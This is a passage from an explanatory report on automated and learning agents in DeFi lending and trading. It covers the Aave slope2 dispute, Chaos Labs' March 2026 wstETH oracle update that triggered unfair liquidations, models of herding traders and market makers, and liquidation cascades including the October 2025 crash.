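On 6 February, utilisation in the ETH pool rose above the 92% kink. Six hours later, with utilisation at 95.4%, the agent cut slope2 from 8% to 6.5%, which by the formula above lowered the borrowing rate from about 5.8% to 5.1%. On 14 February, one account withdrew 69,378 ETH, worth about $139 million, and within hours utilisation reached 99.85%. Borrowers then paid about 9%, close to the curve's maximum of 9.18%. With the fixed slope2 of 20% that Aave had used before the agent, the maximum would have been 22.45%. LlamaRisk argued that the shortages appeared to last longer as a result, and that the agent had broken its published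 minimum of 8% for slope2.

Chaos Labs replied in the same discussion that 8% was only a starting value and that the cut was deliberate. Many borrowers had used staked ETH, which is locked up to help secure Ethereum and earns a yield, as collateral to borrow more ETH. A sudden rate rise might have made them all unwind their positions at once, which could have pushed down the value of the collateral. Chaos Labs also pointed out that the episode left no bad debt.

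Nobody knows how borrowers would have reacted to a rate of 22%, so the outcome can't show who was right. High rates help depositors who want their money back, while low rates help borrowers and may protect the price of their collateral. Designers would have to weigh these interests in a learning agent's reward, and they can't determine the right weights from the records alone.

### The update of 10 March 2026

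A month later, another of Chaos Labs' automated agents caused a loss that can be traced step by step. It controlled a safeguard on the price of tokens such as wstETH, which represents staked ETH and slowly gains value against ordinary ETH as it earns rewards. If someone could inflate wstETH's exchange rate, they could borrow far more than their collateral was worth. Aave therefore caps the rate at

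snapshot rate + permitted growth per second × seconds since the snapshot

If the actual rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap. The snapshot needs regular updates, because the gap between the cap and the actual rate widens over time and leaves more room for manipulation. *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (Chaos Labs, 2025) proposes an agent to make these updates.

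The agent received its authority on the morning of 10 March 2026 and made its first update about two hours later. The *Post-Mortem* (Chaos Labs, 2026) and the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* that activated the agent show what happened:

1. Software running outside the blockchain calculated that the new snapshot should be 1.2282, the exchange rate seven days earlier, with a timestamp from that day.
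2. The snapshot stored on Aave was 1.1572. Reaching the target required an increase of 6.1%, but the agent could raise the snapshot by at most 3% every three days. The new value was therefore only 1.1919.
3. The timestamp had no equivalent limit, so it moved all the way to seven days earlier. The update now paired that date with an exchange rate that was far too low for it.
4. An automation service run by Chainlink, a company that connects blockchains to outside data, submitted the update. The agent's contract already had permission to change Aave's risk settings, so no person had to approve it.
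5. Seven days of permitted growth raised the cap only to 1.1939. The actual exchange rate was about 1.229, so Aave began to value wstETH about 2.85% too low.

The outdated snapshot had caused no such problem before the update. In a follow-up to the post-mortem, Chaos Labs said that nobody had changed it for over a year. At the 9.68% yearly growth limit given for wstETH in the 2025 proposal, one year's growth alone would have put the old cap at 1.269, safely above the actual rate. The update raised the snapshot by 3% but also moved its date forward, which lowered the cap and, with it, the price.

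The borrowers affected had deposited wstETH and borrowed ETH. The price of ETH did not change, so their health factors dropped by the same 2.85% as the price of their collateral. A loan became liquidatable if

health factor before × (1 − 0.0285) < 1

which means a health factor below about 1.029. For example, LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) puts wstETH at $2,534.76 just before the update and $2,462.77 just after, with ETH at $2,062.71 throughout. With a liquidation threshold of 95%, someone who had deposited 100 wstETH and owed 115 ETH would have seen their health factor fall from 1.015 to 0.986.

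Many borrowers were close to the limit because Aave allows larger loans when the prices of the collateral and the debt usually move together. Liquidators closed positions belonging to 34 accounts in 47 transactions within about two minutes. The losses occurred in two Aave markets, Core and Prime, because both used the same price feed for wstETH. Chaos Labs had paused its agents' updates by 13:13 UTC, almost an hour and a half after the error, but the liquidations had already taken place. The correct price returned at 15:54.

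### What the borrowers lost

Reports of the incident gave figures from about $1 million to $27 million. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026), for instance, put the 34 accounts' combined loss at $26 million, but that was the size of the liquidations. The borrowers also had their debts cancelled, so their net loss was much smaller.

| Amount | What it measures |
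|---|---|
| $26.6 million | Debt that liquidators repaid |
| $27.6 million | Collateral that liquidators took |
| $1.03 million, or 499 ETH | Borrowers' loss |
| 141.5 ETH | Part of the liquidators' gains that Aave recovered |
| About 13 ETH | Liquidation fees that Aave had collected |
| At most 345 ETH | Compensation still to come from Aave's treasury |

LlamaRisk attributes $760,806 of the $1.03 million to extra collateral that liquidators took because Aave undervalued it. The other $266,989 was the usual 1% liquidation bonus, which nobody would have earned at the correct price. The *Post-Mortem* splits the loss slightly differently, but its total of 499 ETH was also worth $1.03 million at that day's price. Aave expected to pay at most about 345 ETH from its treasury, after subtracting the recovered gains and the fees.

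Aave had no bad debt because liquidators had repaid the loans in full. Borrowers lost money first, even though all their loans would have been safe at the correct price, and the treasury then compensated them.

### Who was responsible, and what it means for learning agents

The *Post-Mortem* attributes the error to a mismatch between limits on the blockchain and denies that the agent's design was at fault. LlamaRisk replied that the 3% limit was a known, fixed rule and that the off-chain software should have produced an update within it. Testing the update on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the problem before any money moved.

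LlamaRisk has the better case, because the proposal that activated the agent states the 3% limit. Chaos Labs later described the failure as a gap between the off-chain and on-chain parts of the system, and accepted responsibility as the operator. The 5% increase allowed by the 2025 proposal would not have prevented the failure, because wstETH would still have been priced about 1% too low.

None of the public documents on the incident describes the agent as a reinforcement learner. The 2025 proposal describes rules for when to update and calculations based on past yields. LlamaRisk notes that outsiders can't inspect the off-chain code to confirm how it works, but the error can be explained without any learning. The incident is therefore evidence about delegating authority to an automated system, which had permission to change prices that determined whether loans were safe and did so without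 a person checking the result.

A learning agent with the same permission could fail in the same way. Its policy might choose a sensible combination of settings, but a limit could then change one and leave the others as they were. If the agent was trained without the limits, it might never have learned the consequences of the resulting combination. Limiting each setting separately doesn't guarantee a safe result when the settings affect one another.

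Chaos Labs announced its departure from Aave in early April 2026, and its agents published no updates after 8 April. LlamaRisk (2026) took over with manual updates, and has since proposed automating updates again for one class of tokens, under closer control by Aave. Manual updates put people back in charge of each change, but they can be missed. The snapshot behind the March error was out of date because nobody had updated it for more than a year.

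## How many agents trading in one pool lengthen a fall

A single automated agent caused the wstETH liquidations. When many agents trade in one pool, losses can build up even if none of them makes an error, because each agent's orders change the prices that the others react to. Aldridge, who proved when a momentum bonus makes selling the best action, also models a population of herd-followers trading in one constant-product pool. The results are theoretical, and simple simulations confirm the formulas.

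### Equal volatility, longer falls

In the model, the pool's return in each period is

return = β × D + news

D is +1 if the price rose in the previous period and −1 if it fell. The news in each period is equally likely to be good or bad, independent of earlier periods. The feedback β is the push from traders who respond to the last price move. It is positive for herd-followers, who trade in the direction of that move, and negative for opposing traders, who buy after a fall and sell after a rise.

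In a constant-product pool, β is about twice the net order divided by the reserve. Herd-followers who trade a combined 1,000 USDC an hour in the small pool with 200,000 USDC therefore produce a β of 1%.

Suppose the news also has a standard deviation of 1% an hour, and that in a second pool opposing traders trade the same amount, so β is −1%. In both pools, β × D is +1% half the time and −1% the other half. The hourly returns therefore have the same distribution, so every measure based on single hours, including volatility and the frequency of large falls, is the same in both pools.

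The pools differ in the order of their returns. After a fall, herd-followers sell, so the next return is −1% plus news. The price then rises only if the news is better than +1%, which happens 16% of the time if news is normally distributed. A run of falling hours therefore lasts 6.3 hours on average (1/0.159). Opposing traders buy after a fall, so the price rises in the next hour 84% of the time and the average run lasts 1.19 hours. Over 1,000 hours, the price falls in about 500 hours in either pool, but those hours form about 79 runs in the herding pool and about 421 in the opposing pool.

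The run lengths in the table are Aldridge's, and the other figures follow from the same model.

| | Herd-followers (β = 1%) | Opposing traders (β = −1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of hourly returns | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| Hours with a fall of more than 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Average run of falling hours | 6.3 | 1.19 |
| Total fall in an average run | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Average run of hours with falls of more than 2% | 1.19 | 1.00 |

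The gap between 6.3 and 1.19 hours is large only when every fall, however small, counts as stress. With a threshold of 2%, it almost disappears. Herding in this model mainly increases the total loss before the price recovers, and has less effect on the number of severe hours in a row.

Herding also produces the same volatility as opposing trade only when the amounts of each are equal. Adding herd-followers to a pool without feedback raises its volatility from 1% to 1.41%.

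The depth of the pool matters as much as the number of herd-followers. If the herd-followers traded only 500 USDC an hour, β would be 0.5% and the average run would last 3.2 hours. If liquidity providers then withdrew half of each reserve, the same orders would push the price twice as far, and the average run would last 6.3 hours.

### Why traders who pay fees join the herd

Aldridge tests whether profit-seeking traders buy when herd-followers push the price down. These traders can trade in the same direction as the herd-followers, trade against them or stay out. Those who trade in the same direction, called riders, close each position one period later and pay a fee for the round trip.

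In the main example, the herd-followers push the price by 0.3 standard deviations of the news, and the fee is 0.2 standard deviations. If the news has a standard deviation of 1% an hour, the push is 0.3% and the fee is 0.2%.

If the price has just fallen, the herd-followers will sell and push it down by another 0.3%. Orders within the hour execute in a random sequence, so a rider who also sells will on average get a price halfway through this move and gain from the remaining 0.15%.

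An hour later, the rider buys back halfway through the herd-followers' next push. If the price has fallen again, they are still selling and the rider gains another 0.15%. If it has risen, they are buying and the rider loses 0.15%. With q as the probability that the price keeps its direction, the expected profit before the fee is

0.15% + q × 0.15% − (1 − q) × 0.15% = q × 0.3%

The rider's own sale also lowers the price, but buying back raises it by the same amount, so the two effects cancel out on average. A trader who opposes the herd-followers holds the reverse position and loses q × 0.3% plus the fee, so opposing them loses money even if the fee is zero.

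Whether riding is profitable depends on how many others do it. While a fall continues, riders who buy back offset those who open new positions. But when the price turns from rising to falling, riders who bought earlier sell, and so do those opening new positions. Their combined selling makes the new fall more likely to last into a second hour.

In the example, the combined orders of all potential riders would move the price by 1%, more than three times the herd-followers' push.

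| Share of potential riders who ride | Probability that the price keeps its direction | Profit per round trip after the fee | Average run of falling hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.8% | −0.015% | 2.62 |
| 21% | 66.7% | 0 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 72.1% | 0.016% | 3.59 |

Riders lose money and drop out when their share is below 21%, but make money and attract others when it is above that. Aldridge simulated a population of learners that used a simple policy-gradient rule. The share of riders fell to 0.9% when it started at 15%, and rose to 98% when it started at 40%. In both cases, another 15% of the learners started out opposing the herd-followers, and almost all of them stopped doing so.

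Such sudden changes are known to happen when several agents learn together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes research in which a change in how much reinforcement-learning agents explored drastically altered the number and stability of a game's possible outcomes.

However, the tipping in Aldridge's example happens only if the fee is between 0.185% and 0.216%. If the fee is lower, riding is profitable even for the first rider, so everybody joins, and if it is higher, nobody does. A round trip in a pool that charges 0.3% per trade costs 0.6%, so herd-followers would have to push the price by about 0.77% an hour before the first rider made a profit.

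The learners also had far more information than a real agent would. Each of their 400 updates used average profits from 20,000 simulated periods, or more than 900 years of hourly trading in total. A rider in the example earns at most 0.016% per round trip, while news moves the price by about 1%. A real agent would need at least 15,000 round trips, or 1.7 years of hourly trading, to distinguish that profit from zero with reasonable confidence, though stronger herding would be easier to detect.

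### Why market makers don't come straight back

Traders may be willing to oppose herd-followers if doing so earns them money, so Aldridge adds market makers that trade alongside the pool, take the other side of herd-followers' orders and earn a spread. The market makers hold each position for one period and then unwind it.

The market makers' trades offset those of the riders. What matters is the net amount

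z = rider capital − herd orders that market makers absorb

Rider capital of 0.5 means that the riders' combined orders would move the price by 0.5%. With herd orders of 0.3 and no riders, market makers that absorb every order shorten the average run of falling prices from 2.62 hours to 2.00, the same as in a pool with no feedback.

A market maker's profit is the spread minus q × 0.3%, because it loses what a rider gains. With a spread of 0.2%, it breaks even when z is 0.21. If market makers absorb all the herd orders, z reaches this level when rider capital is 0.51. They then leave together, z jumps from 0.21 to 0.51, and the average run of falling hours lengthens from 3.00 to 3.37. (Aldridge lowers the riders' fee to 0.12% in this example so that riding always pays.)

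Once the market makers have left, they no longer absorb herd orders, so nothing is subtracted from rider capital. Rider capital then has to drop below 0.21 before the first market maker can return at a profit. The gap between 0.51 and 0.21 equals the 0.3 of herd orders that the market makers used to absorb.

Suppose rider capital is 0.4. If the market makers are already in the pool, z is 0.1 and each earns about 0.007% per trade. If they have left, z is 0.4 and the first to return would lose about 0.008%. Two pools with the same herd-followers, riders and spread can therefore end up one with market makers and one without, depending only on what happened earlier.

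When Aldridge simulated traders that adjusted gradually, the market makers left when rider capital was about 0.6 and returned when it was about 0.1. The gap between these two levels was wider because the traders adjusted slowly when profits were close to zero.

These market makers differ from the pool's liquidity providers, whose deposits the model holds constant. The daily Uniswap pool data discussed earlier showed no systematic withdrawals when volatility rose, but that is only indirect evidence about market makers outside the pool.

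### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is a second market. News from elsewhere can move the pool's price, but no agent in the model trades on a gap between that price and the price outside. *Complex Markets and Mean Field Games* (2026) presents another theoretical model of a constant-product pool that does include arbitrageurs. Aldridge acknowledges that arbitrageurs can oppose the herd-followers at a profit by buying in the pool when its price drops below the outside price.

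Herding alone is therefore unlikely to cause a long fall in a small ETH pool. The model is more relevant to a token that trades mainly in one pool, or to a crash in which herd-followers sell on every market at once. Arbitrageurs also ignore price gaps too small to cover their costs, so some feedback may persist within those gaps.

The herd-followers' behaviour is also too simple, because they sell the same amount after every fall and never run out of tokens. The trained herd-follower described earlier has nothing left to sell after two sales, and the result for the whole market does not account for this limit.

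If all the herd-followers start fully invested, sell after each of the first two falling hours and then have nothing left, the average run shortens from 6.3 hours to about 3.3. The probability that the fall continues is 84% after each of the first two hours and 50% after each later hour. Longer runs require new sellers or traders who can borrow tokens to sell.

In another simplification, the herd-followers react as strongly to a fall of 0.01% as to one of 10%. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulate 20,000 herding traders who respond more strongly to larger moves over five days. The paper compares two rules for how orders move the price. Doubling an order doubles its effect under the linear rule, which Aldridge also uses, but raises it by only 41% under the square-root rule.

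According to the paper's abstract, a market containing only herding traders is always stable under the linear rule, but the main text calls it unstable when herding is moderately strong. The published parameters support stability at the paper's chosen level of herding, where the feedback from herding is about 0.015, well below the 0.21 needed to overcome the forces that return the price to normal. Small moves die out in such a market because they trigger only small orders.

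The linear rule is a reasonable approximation for small orders in a constant-product pool. Aldridge finds a slightly larger difference between herding and opposing trades when using the exact formula.

### What hourly prices show

Feedback should be visible in the order of returns. One measure is the *variance ratio*, the variance of two-hour returns divided by twice the variance of one-hour returns. The ratio is above 1 if price moves tend to continue and below 1 if they tend to reverse. It would be 1.58 in the example pool with a β of 1% and 0.42 in the one with a β of −1%.

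In the hourly data for AAVE, ETC and SUI, Aldridge and colleagues found ratios between 1.010 and 1.017. None was significantly different from 1, so the data show no net feedback at this time scale. Under the model's assumptions, a ratio of 1.017 would lengthen the average run of falling hours from 2.00 to 2.03. The estimate for ETC is the least precise, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 1.06, would imply an average run of 2.1 hours.

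Large falls did cluster. Runs of hours with losses of more than 2% lasted 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with the 1.02 to 1.04 expected if such hours were independent. For AAVE, an hour with such a loss was followed by another about 11% of the time, although these hours made up only 3% of the total. Aldridge and colleagues attribute the clustering to changes in volatility. Large rises and large falls are both more common in turbulent periods, so large falls occur close together even if nobody is following the last price move. The model leaves out this effect by assuming that the scale of the news never changes.

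These data are only a partial test. They are dollar prices from Yahoo Finance, not prices from a specific pool. Feedback that lasts a few minutes might not show up in hourly prices, and herding during a few crashes might not show up in a two-year average. The effects of traders who follow the herd and traders who oppose it may also have cancelled out. Aldridge suggests comparing periods with more and less herding after allowing for volatility. The proposed detection rules are also based on this method.

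Such a comparison would also settle a disagreement between the two papers. Aldridge and colleagues predict from their separately trained agents that more herding makes crashes more frequent but not longer. Aldridge's model predicts that more herding makes periods of stress longer but not more frequent, as long as the total amount of trading stays the same. The model's prediction is better founded, because the separately trained agents could not affect the market price.

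### Learning agents that steady the market

Other research finds that learning agents can reduce volatility. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, used DDPG to train one, two or five agents in simulated markets based on ten US stocks. The agents' orders moved prices, and their combined wealth was 1%, 5% or 10% of the stock's market value.

Volatility was 0.5% to 3.1% lower with the agents than without them in all nine combinations. The agents learned to buy when prices were low, because demand from other investors tended to return to normal. In Aldridge's pool, herd-followers keep selling after a fall, so profit-seeking traders learn to sell as well. The agents in both studies learned whatever was profitable, and the results were opposite mainly because other traders' behaviour tends to reverse a fall in the first study and prolong it in Aldridge's.

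Gufler and colleagues also tested how far the price moved when the supply of shares suddenly rose by 1%. In eight of the nine combinations, the price moved less than it did without agents. The exception was the market where five agents had 10% of the value between them, where the price moved more. The agents tended to mistake a temporary drop for a lasting fall in demand, so they bought too little.

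The agents also disrupted one another's training, because each agent's random trades moved the price and made it harder for the others to learn how prices normally behave. In the most crowded market, an agent trained alongside four fully informed traders later earned 2.8% more per period than one trained alongside four other learners.

This is the strongest evidence that learning agents can steady a market, but it is of little use for understanding crashes in DeFi. To rule out collusion, the researchers kept the agents from observing anything that depended on past trades. The agents therefore couldn't follow price moves caused by other agents, the behaviour that creates the feedback in Aldridge's model. They also didn't borrow, so nobody could force them to sell.

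Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) find a more mixed result in *Trading against Algorithms*, a theoretical study of one large Q-learning trader among rational investors. A good return raises the trader's expected benefit from buying, so it buys more and pushes the price up further. This makes the market more volatile, especially if the trader is large or learns quickly. Price moves still tend to reverse, because the rational investors anticipate the trader's behaviour and the asset's dividends anchor its value.

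In that market, the variance ratio would be below 1, which in Aldridge's model would be a sign of stabilising trades. The ratio alone therefore can't show whether a learning agent is making a market calmer. Banerjee and Szydlowski also find that when investors need someone to take the other side of their hedges, the trader can make them better off on average, despite the higher volatility.

An agent's reward can also favour stability directly. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Liquidity Games* (2026) simulates bond markets in which each agent is rewarded for its own contribution to the market's liquidity. The agents learn independently and still increase liquidity. A private owner would probably want to be paid to use such a reward.

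Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem*, trained agents that differed in attitude to risk, planning horizon and information in a simulated stock market. The agents developed complementary trading roles and together produced the extreme returns and clusters of high volatility found in real markets. Changes in volatility may therefore come partly from how agents trade, whereas Aldridge treats volatility as a constant feature of the news. But the reward penalised agents for illiquidity and for letting the price stray from the stock's underlying value, so part of the market's stability came from the researchers' design.

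### Simulations in which agents deepen a fall

Simulations with fixed trading rules show more directly how a crowd of agents can deepen a crash. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how language models responded to market events and used those responses to drive hundreds of agents in a simulated stock market. They then set off a crash the size of the May 2010 flash crash in US shares. With 400 agents that sold when prices fell, the drop grew from 9.2% to 17.3%. The agents did not learn from trading rewards, but reinforcement-learning agents that had learned the same selling rule would have placed the same orders.

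Market makers can also worsen a crash. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) simulates 100 rule-based traders, some of whom follow trends while others buy after deep falls or quote prices as market makers. In the simulation, crashes grew mainly through the market makers. In Aldridge's model, by contrast, market makers shorten falls for as long as they stay in the market.

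In *ABIDES-MARL*, Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) trained traders and market makers together in a simulated order book. With suitable limits on the agents' policies, prices gradually came to reflect what an informed trader knew. But when one side had better information, the market makers learned to exploit a trader who had to buy a fixed amount and did so predictably, and the market could stop working properly. Herd-followers are also predictable, so market makers that learn might exploit their orders, whereas Aldridge assumes that market makers absorb them for a fixed spread.

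Agents can sell together even when their policies differ. In the theoretical model in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026), agents summarise market conditions in similar ways and so overlook the same signals. The market in this model can become fragile well before its agents are identical. Differences in their attitudes to risk and learning speeds protect it only up to a point. Their forecasts may also look varied on average and converge only under stress, so a test in calm conditions could miss the danger.

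## How forced liquidations spread losses

Unlike the traders in these models, a borrower whose health factor drops below 1 can't choose when to sell. If liquidators immediately sell the collateral they take, its price can fall far enough to trigger liquidations of other loans. This spiral can happen without voluntary selling by herd-followers, though such selling would speed it up.

### One round of the spiral

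Suppose a borrower has deposited 100 ETH and owes 150,000 USDC, with a liquidation threshold of 80%. The health factor reaches 1 when ETH costs 1,875 USDC. Just below that price, a liquidator repays half the debt, 75,000 USDC, and receives 42 ETH, worth 5% more than the repayment.

The liquidator sells the 42 ETH into a constant-product pool of 1,000 ETH and 1.875 million USDC. Before fees, the sale brings in 75,576 USDC and cuts the pool's price by 7.9%, to about 1,727. The liquidator earns only 576 USDC, because the falling price uses up most of the 3,750 USDC bonus.

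A second borrower has also deposited 100 ETH but owes 145,000 USDC, so this loan becomes unsafe if ETH falls below 1,812.5 USDC. If the protocol now values ETH at 1,727 USDC, someone can liquidate half of this loan too.

| | ETH sold | Pool price afterwards | Health factor, first loan | Health factor, second loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1,875 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| First liquidation | 42 | 1,727 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
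| Second liquidation | 44 | 1,590 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

After two sales, both loans are unsafe again, even though liquidators have already repaid half of each. The liquidations alone caused the fall from 1,875 to 1,590.

The second liquidation happens only if the oracle follows the pool's price. Aave takes most of its prices from Chainlink, whose independent nodes collect prices from outside sources and publish the median (Sevim and Torres, 2026, *Signals and Spoils*). If ETH still trades at 1,875 elsewhere, arbitrageurs soon buy the cheap ETH in the pool, and the oracle barely moves. The spiral continues if liquidations are also pushing down prices on other markets, or if the token hardly trades anywhere else. An oracle error can also start liquidations without a fall in the market, as it did for wstETH borrowers in March 2026.

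Real liquidations have had effects of this size. *Mitigating Decentralized Finance Liquidations with Reversible Call Options* (Qin, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a liquidator who repaid 4.61 million USDC on the lending protocol Compound, received 2,035 ETH and immediately sold 1,933 of them on Uniswap. The pool's price fell by 6.95%. In 18,305 of the 48,364 past liquidations studied, the liquidator sold collateral straight away, and the largest price fall was 26.9%.

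Many liquidators have to sell the collateral immediately because they use flash loans, which must be repaid within the transaction that takes them out. *Systemic fragility in decentralized markets* (Lehar and Parlour, 2022) used liquidations on Aave and Compound to measure how these sales affect prices. Part of the price fall was temporary and part was permanent, and it spread to other exchanges, including some outside the blockchain. The spiral depends on this spread because oracles draw on prices from many markets.

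Most liquidations don't lead to a lasting fall in price, however. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) followed collateral prices for about six hours after each of 28,138 liquidations. The price was still below its level at liquidation at the end of that period in only 19% of cases. Liquidations contribute to a spiral when they come close together, while prices are already falling and few people want to buy.

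### When liquidations fail

A liquidation makes a loan safer only if the collateral is worth more than the debt plus the bonus. For the first borrower above, this requires an ETH price above 1,575 USDC. If ETH drops to 1,550 USDC before anyone liquidates, the collateral is worth 155,000 USDC and the debt is still 150,000. Liquidators who take a 5% bonus will run out of collateral after repaying 147,619 USDC. The protocol is left with 2,381 USDC of bad debt, even though the collateral covered the loan when liquidation began.

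Warmuz, Chaudhary and Pinna (2022) argue in *Toxic Liquidation Spirals* that this flaw in the liquidation rule, rather than unusual volatility in the price of a token called CRV, caused a loss on Aave in November 2022. A user had borrowed almost $40 million of CRV against USDC, and liquidating the position left Aave with bad debt.

Liquidations can also fail when bots can't get their transactions through. On 12 March 2020, ETH lost more than 40% of its value in a day. The lending protocol MakerDAO sold collateral by auction, and bidders had to submit each bid as an Ethereum transaction. Heavy trading pushed up gas prices, and many bots offered too little for gas for their bids to arrive in time. Some of the remaining bidders won ETH for nothing or almost nothing, which left MakerDAO short by several million dollars.

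Borrowers who wanted to repay their loans that day needed DAI, MakerDAO's dollar-tracking token, and their demand pushed its price above one dollar. *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) had described this danger nine months earlier. In its worked example, a falling ETH price triggers three waves of liquidations, and reducing the debt becomes more expensive with each wave.

A learning agent trained with a fixed gas cost, or on months when the network was quiet, could bid too little for gas, as the bots did in March 2020. An agent trained on congested periods might have learned to bid more for gas, or to notice that it had few rivals and could offer very little for the ETH.

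### The crash of 10 October 2025

A trade dispute between the US and China set off the largest liquidation cascade in crypto history. According to Ved's *The Great De-Leveraging*, US President Donald Trump criticised China's new export restrictions and warned of retaliation at about 15:00 UTC, and the announcement of a 100% tariff on Chinese imports followed at 20:50 UTC. US stock markets had closed by then, but crypto trades around the clock. Bitcoin fell from $116,500 to $102,700 within half an hour and ETH lost about 20%, according to Chaos Labs (2025).

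The data provider Amberdata found that exchanges liquidated $6.93 billion of leveraged positions between 20:50 and 21:30, including $3.21 billion in one minute at 21:15. Over 14 hours the total was $9.89 billion. The formal tariff announcement at 20:50 explains most of the delay that puzzled Amberdata, which dates the announcement to 14:57, almost six hours before the cascade started.

Ved counts more than $5 billion in liquidations that day, while FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) puts the total at over $19 billion. *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026) treats $19 billion as a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second, according to an article by Proof of Talk. The same limits may make Amberdata's minute-by-minute timing less precise. Liquidation totals measure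 the full size of the positions, which with high leverage is many times what their owners put in.

#### Centralised exchanges

Most of these positions were perpetual futures on centralised exchanges such as Binance, which hold customers' money and close failing positions themselves. According to Amberdata, unfilled Bitcoin orders within 0.5% of the market price fell from $103.6 million to $1.2 million across seven exchanges. They reached this low at 21:44, almost half an hour after the worst minute of liquidations. During the 40-minute cascade, buy orders averaged about 65% below their starting level. The fall in orders was therefore partly a result of the cascade, but it also made later sales more damaging.

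Binance blamed the crash on the tariff shock, high leverage and the loss of liquidity, and denied that its own systems had caused it. It said that market makers' automated risk controls cut their exposure as prices fell, which removed orders from the market (cryptonewz, 2026). Critics accused the market makers of abandoning their responsibilities (White, *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*), while others saw ordinary risk management by firms with no duty to stay in the market.

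Binance's explanation leaves out part of the exchange's own role. USDe is a token meant to stay at one dollar, backed by crypto and matching bets that the crypto's price will fall. It dropped to about $0.67 on Binance but only to $0.94 on the exchange Bybit and $0.99 on Curve, a decentralised exchange. FTI Consulting explains that Binance valued customers' collateral at its own market price, so accounts that would have been safe at other exchanges' prices lost their positions. In its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, Binance reports about $283 million in compensation and acknowledges that delayed transfers had kept some users from adding collateral.

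*Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026), from the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, also gives tokens like USDe a central role. It describes how their design turned an outside shock into a self-reinforcing spiral.

#### On-chain derivatives and automatic deleveraging

On Hyperliquid, a derivatives exchange that runs on its own blockchain, the cascade also cost traders who had bet correctly. When liquidations can't cover the losses, an exchange can turn to *automatic deleveraging* (ADL) as a last resort, closing profitable positions early and using some of their gains to cover the shortfall.

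Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to buy 100 tokens at $100 each, with tenfold leverage. The exchange tries to sell the tokens at $91, before the trader's money runs out at $90. If the price falls to $88 before a buyer appears, the trader has lost $1,200, which is $200 more than they put up. An insurance fund normally pays the $200. If the fund is empty, the exchange can pick someone who bet on a fall by selling 100 tokens short at $100, and close that position at $90. The short seller then makes $1,000 instead of $1,200, which covers the missing $200.

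*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains that in autodeleveraging (ADL), most exchanges rank profitable traders by their profit multiplied by their leverage and close the highest-ranked positions first. ADL can hurt hedgers. Someone who has shorted a token to protect their own holdings loses the short position but keeps the falling token, and may then sell it. ADL also removes a future buyer, because a short seller normally has to buy tokens to close the position.

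According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), Hyperliquid closed $2.05 billion of positions through auto-deleveraging (ADL) on 10 October, mostly between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, just after the worst minute in Amberdata's figures. White quotes Hyperliquid's founder as saying this was the exchange's first ADL in more than two years for accounts that share collateral between positions.

Chitra estimates that the losing accounts were about $100 million short and that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more from the winners than it needed to. Chitra reconstructed these figures from incomplete public data and revised the method after criticism of an earlier version. Still, the estimate suggests that the rule for sharing losses can add substantially to what some traders lose.

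#### Lending protocols

The crash did little damage to Aave. Chaos Labs reported about $180 million in liquidations and roughly $500,000 in actual and expected bad debt. The liquidations were less than 1% of the $19 billion liquidated across crypto and, as Blockworks points out, smaller than Aave's liquidations in August 2024 ($272 million) and February 2025 ($204 million).

One reason was Aave's oracle, which fixed the price of USDe to that of USDT, another dollar-tracking token. The drop on Binance therefore did not affect Aave borrowers who had used USDe as collateral. A spiral developed on Binance, where the collateral price followed the market, but not on Aave. If the assets behind USDe had really lost value, however, Aave would have kept lending against collateral worth less than the fixed price.

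Other prices on Aave were out of date. For some tokens, Aave auctions the right to liquidate loans immediately after a price update, and on 10 October this arrangement delayed updates by five blocks, or about a minute. The delayed prices of LINK and AAVE were off by 32% and 45% respectively. The market soon rebounded, so the delay caused no further losses, but Chaos Labs acknowledged that the delay could have increased bad debt if prices had kept falling.

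### Where learning agents could enter

A learning agent that trades with leverage could become part of a cascade, and its training data may understate the danger. Ved reports that SUI fell by more than 70% within minutes on 10 October, but the largest hourly fall in the data that Aldridge and colleagues used is only 22%, because much of the drop had reversed by the end of the hour. An agent with twofold leverage would survive a 22% fall but lose everything in a 70% fall. If it were trained on hourly closing prices, it would learn to treat that leverage as safe.

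An agent could also learn to reduce its debt before its position is liquidated. At a price of 1,875, the first borrower in the example would have to sell 44 ETH to raise the health factor to 1.25, ignoring the effect on the price. The borrower would avoid the liquidation bonus but put as much ETH on the market as the liquidation did. At 2,000, selling 31 ETH would have been enough. Agents that act early could therefore make a cascade smaller, provided they don't all sell at once.

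Learning could also change what liquidators do. In the example, the liquidator who took 42 ETH earned 576 USDC before fees. Taking only 24.7 ETH would have earned 1,089 USDC and left the pool's price at 1,786 instead of 1,727. The remaining loan would also have been safe. An agent rewarded for immediate profit might learn to make smaller sales. One that also values later rewards might find a larger sale more profitable if the oracle follows the pool's price down and other loans become unsafe. Lehar and Parlour found evidence consistent with strategic behaviour by liquidators, though they don't link it to machine learning.

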